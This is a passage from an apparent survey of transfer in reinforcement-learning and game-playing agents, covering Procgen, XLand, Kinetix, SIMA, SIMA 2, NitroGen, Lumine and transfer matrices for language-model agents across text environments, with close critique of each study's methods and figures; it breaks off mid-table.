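A new Procgen game changes much more than the reward. In *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer*, Schmied, Paischer and colleagues (2024) trained one network on 12 of the games and held out the other four. The data came from specialist agents, each trained on 200 levels of one game, with 2 million steps per game. The researchers tested the network on familiar and new levels of the 12 training games, and on the four held-out games.

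The network is a decision transformer with an external memory. The memory starts empty in a new game and fills with the agent's own experience as it plays. The agent retrieves parts of that experience that resemble its current situation, favouring those from high-scoring episodes. If it can learn from this context without changing its weights, its scores should rise from one episode to the next. Its scores did rise in a simple grid world where it had to find an invisible goal.

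The agent's memory raised its average scores above those of earlier methods in all three Procgen tests, but none of the agents improved over successive episodes. The higher scores therefore can't come from learning the new game during the test. They also don't show that training on 12 games helped with the other four, because the competing agents had trained on the same 12.

Schmied and colleagues suspect that 12 games are too few for this ability to emerge. They also point out that an agent trained only to predict the next recorded action cannot judge whether an action was good, so it may repeat its own mistakes. The grid worlds may have been easier partly because an agent can solve them only by remembering earlier attempts. In Procgen, it can play adequately using only what it currently sees, so training does less to teach it to use its memory.

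*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers created four extra games and used them to evaluate submissions end to end. This tests whether a learning method works on a new game, but it doesn't test zero-shot transfer, which would require an agent to carry over what it has already learned.

### XLand: many goals, one set of physics

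Procgen varies the level but keeps the goal, while XLand, a 3D world from DeepMind, varies both. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) builds XLand's goals from simple relations, such as being near a purple sphere or seeing an opponent, which can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The terrain, objects and other players also change from task to task, but the controls, first-person view and physics stay the same. The agent receives a description of its goal, so it avoids the difficulty MuZero faced on new Meta-World tasks.

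After training on about 700,000 games, the agent earned at least some reward on every held-out evaluation task that a human could solve. Fine-tuning it on hand-written tasks for 100 million steps each, or about 30 minutes, raised rewards by an average of 340% over its zero-shot performance.

The comparison between pretraining and training from scratch uses a different measure, reward as a share of 900, which is the number of time steps in an episode and therefore a generous upper limit. Agents trained from scratch for 100 million steps reached about 9% and earned no reward in most tasks. The pretrained agent reached 39% without fine-tuning and 77% with it. Pretraining clearly helped, although it used far more than 100 million steps itself.

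An increase from 39% to 77% is only about a doubling, so the 340% is probably an average of the percentage gains on individual tasks. Suppose one task's reward rises from 50 to 500 and another's from 600 to 800. The total doubles from 650 to 1,300, but the average percentage gain is 467%, because the first task started so low that its gain is 900%.

The agent also failed completely at some hand-written tasks. In one, it had to reach an object across a chasm by building a ramp, but it fell in and could not get out. Its training had never included a place it could not escape.

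### Kinetix: many bodies, one goal

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) keeps the goal fixed and varies the body the agent controls. Each level is a two-dimensional scene of shapes, joints, motors and thrusters, and the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one without letting the green shape touch anything red. Depending on how the parts fit together, the agent may have to drive a car, swing a pole or make a robot walk.

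The agent trained on randomly generated scenes for 5 billion steps, concentrating on those it could sometimes solve. The researchers tested it on 74 levels they had designed by hand. Without further training, it solved most of the small levels and several medium ones, but progress on large levels was slow. The generator could in principle have produced any of the 74, so they are new levels of the kind it trained on rather than a new kind of environment.

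Fine-tuning on the large levels generally worked much better than training from scratch. The clearest case is Car-Ramp, in which a car has to back away from its target to gain enough speed to jump a gap. Backing away reduces reward at first, and agents trained only on this level never reached the target in a billion steps. The pretrained agent succeeded about 5% of the time before any training on the level. It could learn from those occasional successes, and after a little fine-tuning it succeeded reliably.

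Matthews and colleagues stress that pretraining made an otherwise unsolved level solvable in only two of the 74 cases, and the pretrained Car-Ramp result comes from a single run. Pretraining slowed learning on another level, Thruster-Large-Obstacles, so transfer can be negative even when the physics, the goal and the way the agent perceives the scene are familiar.

General-purpose models have also struggled with larger Kinetix levels. *DeepPHY* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 solved over 60% of small levels but fewer than 15% of large ones.

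### Breadth within a family and across families

These experiments suggest that breadth within a family of tasks differs from breadth across families. Tasks belong to the same family if they share most of what the agent perceives, what its actions do and how the world responds. Training on more tasks from one family has repeatedly improved performance on new tasks in that family. There is much less evidence that training on more families prepares an agent for a new one. In a single study, Mandi and colleagues found that pretraining helped on new CoinRun levels but made little difference on new Atari games.

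Tasks within a family can vary in several ways, and Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested these separately in *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*. In their grid world, Banyan, an agent combines objects in the right order to make a target object. The map, the objects in a recipe and the recipe's structure can each change, while the rules for combining objects stay fixed. Greater variety in any of the three reduced the drop in performance when the agent moved to new examples of the same kind. New maps and objects let the agent reuse a familiar order of steps. Practice on many recipe structures helped even though each new structure required a different order.

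However, the training and test tasks always varied in the same respect, so the experiment doesn't show whether practice on thousands of maps would prepare an agent for a new recipe structure. More variety did not always help. Over a sequence of ten sets of tasks, agents with very diverse training stopped improving on new sets but kept improving on old ones. Seth and colleagues found the same pattern in Kinetix.

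A new mode of an Atari game is harder to classify. In one mode of Freeway, the traffic is heavier and faster, but the chicken, the road and the joystick are the same. The mode belongs to the same family as the original if we judge by what they share. Scaled Q-learning's gains on altered versions of familiar games fit this classification, though it made no such gains on Space Invaders.

An agent that has trained on one mode has never seen the traffic speed vary. It may have learned when to step forward at that particular speed, just as Cobbe and colleagues' agents learned a fixed sequence of levels and almost nothing else. It could easily fail in the new mode at first, then learn it quickly because so much else is familiar. The mode would then look like a new game if the agent were only tested zero-shot, but like a new level if it were fine-tuned.

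The XLand chasm raises the same problem. The controls and physics were familiar, but every pit in training had a way out, so the agent had no reason to learn to avoid pits. To predict whether an agent will cope with a change, a researcher needs to know whether the changed feature varied during training, not just whether the game is the same.

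## Zero-shot transfer to unseen video games: SIMA, SIMA 2 and NitroGen

Commercial 3D games can differ in almost everything players do. In No Man's Sky, they fly between planets and trade, while in Valheim they hunt, build shelters and fight mythological monsters. But people play both with a screen, keyboard and mouse, and several research groups have built agents that play the same way. These groups can therefore test what an agent can still do in a game it has never trained on.

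### One interface for every game

SIMA, Google DeepMind's 2024 agent, receives the screen image and a written instruction, such as "go to the spaceship". It responds with key presses and mouse movements, and has no access to the game's internal data. Its network therefore needs no new parts for a new game, whereas Vintix II would need new parts for a new domain.

The interface also lets an agent benefit from conventions that many games share. Abi Raad and colleagues point out that most games use the left mouse button to grab or interact with things. A shared joystick helped Atari agents less, because its button does different things in different games.

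The instruction gives the agent its goal from the start, as in XLand. An agent told to "collect wood" still needs to recognise wood and work out how to collect it in that game.

### SIMA: leaving out one game at a time

SIMA learned by imitating people. Some played freely and described their actions afterwards, while others worked in pairs, one giving instructions and the other carrying them out. Most of the instructions it learned to follow take less than about ten seconds. The network processes the screen with two pretrained encoders, one trained to match images with text and the other to predict video, and outputs eight actions at a time.

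An imitator can learn to do whatever people usually do in a given scene and ignore the instruction. To counter this, SIMA computes a score for each action with the instruction and again without it, then exaggerates the difference:

guided score = score with instruction + λ × (score with instruction − score without instruction)

Suppose the instruction is "turn left" and λ is 1. Turning left scores 2 with the instruction and 0.5 without it, while walking forward scores 2.5 with it and 3 without it. Walking forward would win without guidance, but the guided scores are 3.5 for turning left and 2 for walking forward. Abi Raad and colleagues tested this technique in three research environments, where SIMA did noticeably worse without it.

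They compared SIMA with four other kinds of agent:

| Agent | Training environments | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist | Only the target | Joint training against training on one environment |
| Held-out agent | All except the target | Zero-shot transfer |
| Agent without pretrained encoders | All | The value of earlier training on images and video |
| Agent without language | All | How far plausible behaviour gets without an instruction |

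SIMA outscored the specialists in all three research environments and all four commercial games, by 67% on average. IMPALA had the opposite result on Atari, where joint training lowered scores on most games. The 3D environments have more in common than Atari games do, but the supply of data probably matters too. An Atari specialist can generate as much play as it needs, while a SIMA specialist has only a fixed set of human recordings, so examples of walking and grabbing from other games would help it more.

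The 67% average may overstate the benefit. Abi Raad and colleagues evaluated nearly all the agents after 1.2 million training steps, by which time a specialist could have overfitted to its one environment. They guarded against this only for Goat Simulator 3, where they had little data, by using the specialist's best checkpoint, from 400,000 steps. The average is also relative, so, like XLand's 340%, it gives a lot of weight to gains from a low starting score.

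The specialists, however, used the same pretrained encoders as SIMA, which the researchers had fine-tuned on images from several of the environments. The baseline therefore already included some visual transfer, and the 67% comes from learning to act in more environments.

SIMA's lead was statistically significant in every environment, but the tests compared scores across tasks. Each specialist had only one seed, so the tests don't measure how much its score would vary between seeds. The same limitation applies to the ablations. Removing the pretrained encoders significantly lowered performance overall, but the difference was significant in only four of the seven environments.

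### Common skills and game-specific ones

The held-out agents almost always outperformed the agent without language, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist. The agent without language is a harder baseline than random play because it had trained on the target game and could behave plausibly there, lacking only the instruction. A held-out agent that beats it must be making some effective use of language in a game it has never played.

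Goat Simulator 3 is the best test of zero-shot transfer because its images were not used to fine-tune the encoders. The player is a goat that can lick, headbutt, climb and drive in a world with exaggerated physics. The held-out agent performed about as well there as the specialist, so its success can't have depended on encoders adapted to the game's graphics. But the specialist had little training data for this game, which made it easier to match.

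The held-out agents and the specialists also had different strengths, even where their total scores were similar. The held-out agents could follow general instructions such as "go down the hill", pick out an object by its colour, and grab it with the left mouse button, but they fell short on actions specific to the new game. The specialists were better at those actions but worse at the common skills that the held-out agents had practised in many other environments.

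The comparison therefore depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a held-out agent succeeds at 50% of general tasks and 10% of game-specific ones, while a specialist succeeds at 30% and 40%. If the test contains equal numbers of each, the specialist leads 35% to 30%. If three quarters of the tasks are general, the held-out agent leads 40% to 32.5%.

This helps explain the held-out agent's particularly strong result in WorldLab, a research environment whose tests contain many general tasks. WorldLab also runs on the same engine as the other in-house environments. And the WorldLab specialist may have been weak, because some of its training recordings came from older versions of the environment with different dynamics.

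### SIMA 2: a language model at the controls

SIMA learned language from scratch, so it could follow only instructions that used words from its training data. For *SIMA 2*, Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025) started from Gemini Flash-Lite, which already had a broad command of language and is one of the faster and less capable versions of Google's Gemini model. They fine-tuned it on recordings of people playing in ten environments, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The model writes its actions as text, which another program converts into key presses and mouse movements.

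Gemini Pro also added reasoning and dialogue to recordings of successful play, which made up a small part of the training data. SIMA 2 can therefore write out an intermediate step before acting. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it first inferred that this meant the red house.

On the environments it trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA. The researchers also tested both agents on two games that neither had trained on:

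- ASKA is a Viking survival game in which the player builds and runs a village.
- MineDojo is a set of tasks in Minecraft, of which the researchers used 50, each with 15 different starting configurations.

SIMA 2's success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA's in both ASKA and MineDojo. In ASKA, SIMA could do little more than open the map or pick up a nearby object, while SIMA 2 could search for a campfire and use unfamiliar menus. In MineDojo, SIMA completed only two types of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of the 50 categories, although this count does not measure how reliably it completed them.

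For comparison, Bolton and colleagues recruited people who had general video game experience but had never played either game. On their first attempts, these players succeeded at about 32% of 25 ASKA tasks and 19% of 16 MineDojo tasks. The researchers conclude that SIMA 2's initial ability is approaching that of a newcomer, but caution against comparing the scores too directly. People more often ran out of time, while the agent more often failed because it explored poorly.

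Counting only first attempts also removes most of the human advantage. According to Bolton and colleagues, a person can learn a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks. The baseline measures how well people play an unfamiliar game, which is appropriate for a zero-shot comparison, but it gives little indication of how they would compare with SIMA 2 after half an hour of play.

SIMA 2 also played The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player cleans up a planet with a suction device. It got through the first 15 to 20 minutes and used the on-screen words "absorb" and "hold" to work out how to operate the device. Reading lets an agent learn a game-specific control without having practised it, which no Atari agent in the earlier experiments could do. But a person gave SIMA 2 instructions throughout, so the test shows that it could carry out unfamiliar steps but doesn't show that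 it could plan the sequence.

### Gemini's knowledge or practice in other games

SIMA 2 is clearly better than SIMA in new games, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from training on other games, because the two agents differ in their base model, training data and training methods. Gemini had presumably learned a lot about Minecraft, and the researchers chose MineDojo partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use such knowledge. ASKA is a better test of how SIMA 2 plays an unfamiliar game because it only became available in June 2024.

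Training on games was important. Without it, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. General knowledge of objects, such as campfires, is evidently not enough for a model to work out how far to move the mouse to face them.

Bolton and colleagues report no scores for untuned Gemini on ASKA or MineDojo. It would probably do badly there too, since it would have the same trouble with the controls. In that case, SIMA 2's lead over it would establish positive transfer from game training as a whole, but not whether training on ten environments was better than training on one. Practice in a single game might be enough to teach the model to move and click, with Gemini's general knowledge supplying the rest.

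Two experiments that the SIMA 2 study does not include would distinguish between these explanations. The first would repeat the earlier SIMA design, leaving one game out of training at a time and comparing each resulting agent with a specialist. The second would fine-tune one Gemini model on one game and another on ten, using the same total amount of data for each, and test both on ASKA.

The SIMA 2 paper includes one cleaner test of transfer, in photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a world model that creates interactive environments from text descriptions. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, mostly on finding its way to objects. A Gemini model scored its attempts from 0 to 100, and the agent then trained on the scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the urban tasks and on most tasks in natural scenes, where it hadn't practised.

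This test compares SIMA 2 before and after the extra practice, so the base model and all earlier training are the same. The gain in natural scenes is therefore good evidence that practice in one kind of scene can help in another. However, the transfer is only between navigation tasks in worlds from the same generator. The scores also came from a Gemini-based judge like the one that guided training, so SIMA 2 may have learned behaviour that this judge overrates.

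SIMA 2 also practised in ASKA. At first it reached the judge's success threshold on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually on all of them. After broader practice on tasks that Gemini set, it could follow a person's instructions to build a shelter within an hour of starting a new game. This is fine-tuning rather than zero-shot transfer. The experiment also doesn't measure how much the other games helped, because it didn't include an agent that practised equally long from a different starting point. But SIMA 2's zero-shot ability gave it some successes to learn from, as pretraining did on Car-Ramp in Kinetix.

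### What game training cost the base model

Fine-tuning on key presses and mouse movements can make a language model forget other abilities. Bolton and colleagues mixed some of Gemini's ordinary training data with the gameplay to limit this. They then tested the model on three standard benchmarks. The changes below are percentages of the score that Gemini achieved without game training:

| Benchmark | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning as well |
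|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

If the original model had solved 60% of the AIME problems, for example, it would have solved about 45% after supervised training and 51% after reinforcement learning.

The researchers call this "only a minor regression" and conclude that an agent can learn to act without sacrificing its reasoning. That description is reasonable for programming but harder to defend for mathematics and science, where the finished agent lost about a sixth to a fifth of its original score. The losses are still much smaller than in earlier work they cite, where training only on actions destroyed a model's ability to hold a conversation.

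The GPQA result is worse than it looks, because its multiple-choice questions have four options and guessing alone scores 25%. If the original score were 65%, a relative loss of 19.5% would reduce it to about 52%, and the margin over guessing would shrink by almost a third, from 40 points to 27.

Bolton and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning caused no significant further loss. However, the final model scored about 5% lower on programming, 4% lower on science and 14% higher on mathematics than the model after supervised training. They give no error margins, so it is hard to tell whether any of these changes is more than noise. The apparent recovery in mathematics is particularly uncertain because an AIME exam has only 15 questions.

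None of the three benchmarks measures whether the losses affect performance in games, which rarely require solving equations. The study also describes a way around the losses, in which a separate, larger Gemini Pro model watches recent play and gives SIMA 2 instructions. The larger model keeps its reasoning ability because it is never trained on key presses, and SIMA 2 only has to carry out the next step.

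### NitroGen: a thousand games and two tests

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained an agent on far more games but without language. They collected online videos in which players display a picture of their gamepad in a corner of the screen, with the pressed buttons highlighted. A vision model read the inputs from these pictures, identifying button states with 96% accuracy. After removing segments with little activity, the researchers had 40,000 hours of play from more than 1,000 games. They hid the gamepad picture during training so that the agent couldn't copy the inputs from it.

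NitroGen learned by behaviour cloning. It sees a single frame and outputs the next 16 gamepad actions, and the game pauses while it computes them. Without fine-tuning, it had some success in every kind of game tested, including on procedurally generated levels. However, the tested games weren't systematically excluded from its training data, so these tests are closer to Procgen's tests on new levels than to SIMA 2's tests in ASKA.

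For the transfer experiments, the researchers left one game out of pretraining, fine-tuned on it, and compared the result with a network trained from scratch. Both networks had the same design, data from the new game and computing budget for learning it. This is a T_fine comparison rather than a zero-shot one. They tried two games:

| New game | Tasks | Relative gain over training from scratch |
|---|---|---|
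| Roguelike seen from above | Average | 10% |
| 3D action role-playing game | Average | 25% |
| 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of data | Combat | 52% |
| As above | Navigation | 25% |
| As above | Specific to the game | 5% |

The widely quoted figure of "up to 52%" is therefore the best result for one type of task in one game. It is also a relative improvement, so an increase in success rate from 25% to 38% would count as 52%.

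Pretraining helped most with skills that many games require and hardly at all with mechanics specific to one, a pattern similar to SIMA's. Magne and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped less with the roguelike because that game's style and mechanics were less common in the training data, whereas action role-playing games made up 34.9% of the hours. This is plausible, but only two games were compared, so another difference between them could also explain the gap.

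The smaller gains may not be reliable either. The researchers tested NitroGen without fine-tuning on three tasks per game, with five attempts at each. If the transfer tests were similar in size, a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 13 points for each network, which is far too large to detect an improvement from 50% to 55%. Averaging over several amounts of training data would reduce the noise, but perhaps not enough.

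Magne and colleagues state that NitroGen reacts only to what is on the screen and can't plan far ahead, so any skills it transferred to combat in a new game were quick reactions. Its training data are also skewed towards action games, so the experiment gives little reason to expect similar gains in strategy games.

### Lumine: one training game

Lumine, an agent from ByteDance, is a test of whether training on many games is necessary. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model with 7 billion weights, and taught it to play only Genshin Impact, a large open-world game with exploration, combat, puzzles and menus. The agent trained on 1,731 hours of human play, then on 200 hours with instructions, and finally on 15 hours with annotators' written explanations of the players' decisions. About a fifth of the data in the first two stages was general web material.

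Lumine receives five images a second and can change its key presses 30 times a second. It writes out a thought only when the situation seems to call for one. It completed the first act of Genshin Impact's story in 56 minutes, compared with averages of 78 minutes for new players and 53 for experts. The researchers then ran it on three other games, with no further training and the same prompt:

| New game | Main differences from Genshin Impact | Lumine | New human players |
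|---|---|---|---|
| Wuthering Waves | New world and story, but similar controls and combat | First two missions in 107 minutes | 101 minutes |
| Honkai: Star Rail | Turn-based combat, separate zones, no jumping | First chapter and the start of the second in 7 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Black Myth: Wukong | Realistic graphics, hidden status displays, much harder combat | Basic movement and fighting, but no longer tasks | Not reported |

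The human averages are only a rough guide because they come from five players, some of whom skipped the story while others explored. Lumine was nearly as fast as these players in a game it had not been trained to play. Wuthering Waves came out after the cut-off for Qwen2-VL's training data, so that data is unlikely to have included anything about the game.

Lumine made errors when it carried over habits from Genshin Impact that didn't apply in other games. In Honkai: Star Rail, it repeatedly tried to cross gaps to reach a quest marker, although the characters can't jump. In combat, it used keys it knew from Genshin Impact, which sometimes worked because the two games share some of them, but it didn't understand that certain attacks require choosing a target. It lost the final boss fight several times and won only after lowering the difficulty. In Black Myth: Wukong, it mistook gameplay for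 a cutscene when the status displays disappeared, and waited for it to end.

These are local cases of negative transfer within a largely successful result. An agent with no experience of Genshin Impact wouldn't have had that reason to try jumping those gaps, but it might also have been unable to reach them.

Completing a five-hour chapter may also require less planning than its length suggests. Lumine relied heavily on the games' quest markers, which show the player where to go next. Its memory holds about four seconds of play and its latest written thought. In the later acts of Genshin Impact, it sometimes started a detour around a wall, forgot that the direct route was blocked, and turned back towards the marker. It could still finish because the game kept showing where to go and it eventually got past most obstacles by trying different routes.

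Lumine shows that zero-shot transfer to a similar game doesn't require training on many games, though it doesn't rule out a benefit from breadth. Genshin Impact is itself unusually varied, with climbing, swimming, fighting, shopping and puzzles within one set of rules. Performance also declined as the new games became less similar, and training on a turn-based game or one without jumping might have prevented some of the errors. As with SIMA 2, the contribution of the base model is unclear, because Tan and colleagues report no results for untuned Qwen2-VL on the new games.

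Training on many games also has some support. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Game-TARS, a keyboard-and-mouse agent, on a mixture of many games, other computer tasks and general data, and report that it came close to human performance on web games it hadn't trained on. But nobody has tested Lumine, Game-TARS and SIMA 2 on the same unfamiliar games, and their base models and training data differ so much that even a shared test couldn't isolate the effect of training on more games. Isolating it would require training two copies of one base model for the same number of hours, one on a single game and the other on many.

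## Transfer of reasoning: language-model agents trained in one environment and tested in others

Researchers can separate what a model already knew from what it learned in each environment by training copies of one base model in different environments, then testing every copy in all of them. This is expensive with commercial 3D games but much cheaper with text environments, where a language model reads a description of its situation and writes its next action. Several research groups did this with text environments in 2026.

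A language model brings general knowledge to an environment it has never practised in. Asked to buy a red cotton shirt in a simulated shop, it knows what a shirt is and what a search bar does, so it sometimes succeeds straight away. Random play is therefore too low a floor for the zero-shot comparison. A better one is the score of the same model before training:

T(s → t) = S(model after training in s, t) − S(same model before training, t)

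Here s is the source environment and t is the target. A negative result is both negative transfer and forgetting, because a language model already has some ability in t before it trains on s. SIMA 2, for example, lost some of Gemini's ability in mathematics. An Atari network that starts from random weights has almost no prior ability to lose.

The usual training method, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with one another:

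advantage = (reward of the attempt − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful attempt then gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the update makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. The calculation does not include the model's performance anywhere else.

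### A transfer matrix and how to read it

A transfer matrix has a row for each source environment and a column for each target. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, built one from five text environments. In WebShop the agent buys a product that matches a request, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, and in TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items. ALFWorld is a simulated house with chores, and BabyAI is the grid world that Gato also trained on. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 3 and 7 billion weights, in one environment at a time. The larger model's scores changed as follows:

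| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 | |
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 | +4.7 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 | +3.1 |
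| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** | −3.2 |

In the last row, the model was trained in BabyAI and scored 21.8 points higher there. In environments it had not trained in, it gained 5.6 points in TextCraft and 1.6 in ALFWorld, but lost 1.8 in SearchQA and 18.3 in WebShop, where its score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. The bold entries on the diagonal measure learning in the training environment, and only the other entries measure transfer between environments.

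### Many small gains and one large loss

Across both models, training in one environment raised the score in another in 28 of 40 cases. The gains averaged only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger, compared with 51 and 41 points in the training environments. Transfer within an environment was much stronger. Training only on the easier WebShop tasks raised the larger model's score on the harder ones from 17.4 to 77.5. The contrast is similar to the one between transfer to new levels and transfer to new games in Procgen.

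The best transfer was from SearchQA to WebShop, where the larger model improved more than it did in SearchQA itself. Before training, it tended to paste the whole shopping request into the search bar. Training on SearchQA taught it to search for the important details and pick them out of a long page, which also helps in WebShop. Training in ALFWorld didn't teach these skills. In a SearchQA example that Xi and colleagues examined, the ALFWorld agent kept issuing nearly identical searches until it failed.

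Improvement also varied by target environment. Every agent trained elsewhere did better in TextCraft and BabyAI, but only three of eight did in ALFWorld, and three of eight in SearchQA. Xi and colleagues point out that ALFWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, so an agent gets no hint about what it did wrong.

Xi and colleagues attribute the drop in WebShop performance after training on BabyAI to a difference in interface. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and the other four environments do not, so in their account the model came to rely on the list and could not choose valid actions without it. This is plausible, but some of their results don't fit. The same model improved slightly in TextCraft and ALFWorld, which also lack a list and are stricter than WebShop about invalid actions. The smaller model also trained with the lists, but its WebShop score rose by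 13.1 points. Removing the list from BabyAI during training would test the explanation directly.

Training in a second environment barely reduced performance in the first. The larger model scored 86.5 in WebShop after training there and 86.3 after further training in TextCraft. Its TextCraft score was 82.5, slightly higher than the 80.9 of a model trained only in TextCraft. Training in all five environments one after another worked about as well as mixing them, although the model lost more performance in ALFWorld and SearchQA.

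Sequential training preserved performance less well in environments outside the sequence. A model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order, which the researchers attribute to starting with the environment that gives more feedback.

### Losses almost everywhere

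Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that training agents in one environment usually made them worse in others. They used Llama-3.1-8B and four environments: WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and Sokoban. SciWorld is a laboratory with more complicated procedures than ALFWorld, and Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck.

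The base model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so training elsewhere could hardly lower its success rates there. The researchers therefore prepared two starting models. One had 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate in that environment to 34.4%. The other, here called the warmed-up model, had supervised training on expert demonstrations from SciWorld and on the model's own play in ALFWorld and WebShop. They then trained each starting model in one environment for 150 steps, with three seeds.

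The warmed-up model got worse in every environment it wasn't training in:

| Trained in | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt | Average change in the other three (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | −2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | −3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | −4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | −6.7 |

The two middle columns show the properties that Liu and colleagues propose as predictors of transfer. They measure state-information richness, the amount of information an agent has to process, by the average length of an observation. They measure planning complexity by the average number of steps the warmed-up model takes, counting each failed attempt as 50 steps, the maximum. SciWorld and Sokoban score high on both measures, while WebShop attempts take few steps and ALFWorld observations are short.

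Liu and colleagues report no correlation coefficient. The four environments' ranking in the last column has a rank correlation of 0.4 with their ranking by richness and 0.6 with their ranking by planning complexity, where 1 would mean the same order. A random ordering of four items would produce a correlation at least this high 38% of the time for richness and 21% of the time for planning complexity. Liu and colleagues call their evidence indicative rather than conclusive.

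Neither measure captures its concept very well. Failed attempts count as 50 steps, so planning complexity mostly reflects how often the model fails. Sorting the environments by planning complexity gives the same order as sorting them by the warmed-up model's success rate, which ranges from 14.1% in Sokoban to 38.3% in WebShop. An environment could score highly because its instructions are confusing, even if it requires little planning. Observation length depends on formatting as well as content. For Sokoban, the researchers listed the coordinates of walls and objects instead of showing the usual grid, because the model couldn't learn from the grid.

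They did check one competing explanation, that agents forget more in other environments simply because they learn more in their own. Doubling the training in Sokoban raised the warmed-up model's gain there from 36 to 68 points, more than the 61 points it had gained in ALFWorld. Sokoban still ranked above ALFWorld as a source, but the model's average loss in the other environments grew to 4.7 points, the same as for WebShop. The amount of training therefore explains some of the difference, but not all.

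### Adding irrelevant text

Liu and colleagues tested richness by changing it directly, since it is easier to change than planning complexity. In half of the training attempts, they added irrelevant details to the observations, such as the colour of a wall, without changing the task, actions or rewards.

Of 15 comparisons on untrained environments, 11 improved, three got worse and one stayed the same, with an average gain of 2.8 percentage points. The largest gains went to agents that had lost the most. After training in Sokoban, for example, the model that began with WebShop practice scored 15.0% in WebShop without the additions and 24.8% with them, but it had started at 34.4%. The added text mostly reduced the damage. In one case it produced a clear gain, raising the ALFWorld score of the warmed-up model trained in WebShop from 17.0% to 25.8%, above its starting score of 21.9%. (Some of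 the relative improvements that the researchers report are too high. For the model that began with WebShop practice and then trained further there, they give 35.5%, but their success rates imply 22%.)

This experiment is good causal evidence that adding irrelevant text can reduce negative transfer, but weaker evidence that Sokoban and ALFWorld differ in transfer because they differ in richness. The added text made observations longer and more varied, and it also trained the agent to ignore distractions. Adding the same irrelevant sentence every time would help separate the effect of length from that of variety. Liu and colleagues also suggest showing a random WebShop page on a monitor in ALFWorld, but WebShop would then no longer be fully held out, because the agent would have seen text from it during training.

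They did not manipulate planning complexity, so the evidence for its effect is only correlational.

### Warm-up training and written reasoning

Comparing the two starting models suggests that warm-up training, also called mid-training, protects performance in the environments it includes. Training in Sokoban reduced WebShop success from 34.4% to 15.0% in the model without warm-up, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% in the warmed-up model. The warm-up data did not include Sokoban, and the warmed-up model lost more there. Training in WebShop reduced its Sokoban score from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the score of the model without warm-up barely changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%.

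The researchers chose which model got the warm-up, so this is experimental evidence that the warm-up matters. But the other model had also practised in WebShop, and Sokoban was the only environment in the comparison that the warm-up left out. Repeating the experiment with Sokoban included and another environment left out would test whether coverage is what matters.

Liu and colleagues also trained and tested agents that acted without first writing out their reasoning. After training in ALFWorld, the warmed-up model succeeded in WebShop 30.5% of the time with written reasoning and 1.0% without it. Omitting the reasoning often made little difference in the training environment, and the model that began with WebShop practice did slightly better in ALFWorld without it (77% compared with 73%). The researchers suggest that an agent can do well in its training environment by using shortcuts that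 fail elsewhere, and that writing out its reasoning makes it less likely to rely on them.

However, three of the five agents trained elsewhere and tested in Sokoban did better without reasoning. The agents without reasoning lacked it in both training and testing, so the results can't show whether reasoning helps an agent learn more transferable behaviour or only helps it cope with a new environment during the test. Testing each trained agent with and without reasoning would distinguish the two.

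### Gym-V's breadth score

Meng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Gym-V*, tested transfer between visual tasks. For tasks that need only a single answer, they trained a vision-language model on one of six categories at a time, holding out two environments per category for testing. Even the diagonal of their matrix therefore measures performance in new environments, though of a familiar kind. Scores are multiplied by 100, and the entries are changes from the untrained model:

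| Trained on | Algorithmic | Cognition | Geometry | Graphs | Logic | Puzzles | B | Net sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | **+0.9** | +15.5 | +2.1 | +0.5 | +9.2 | +0.5 | 28.7 | 28.7 |
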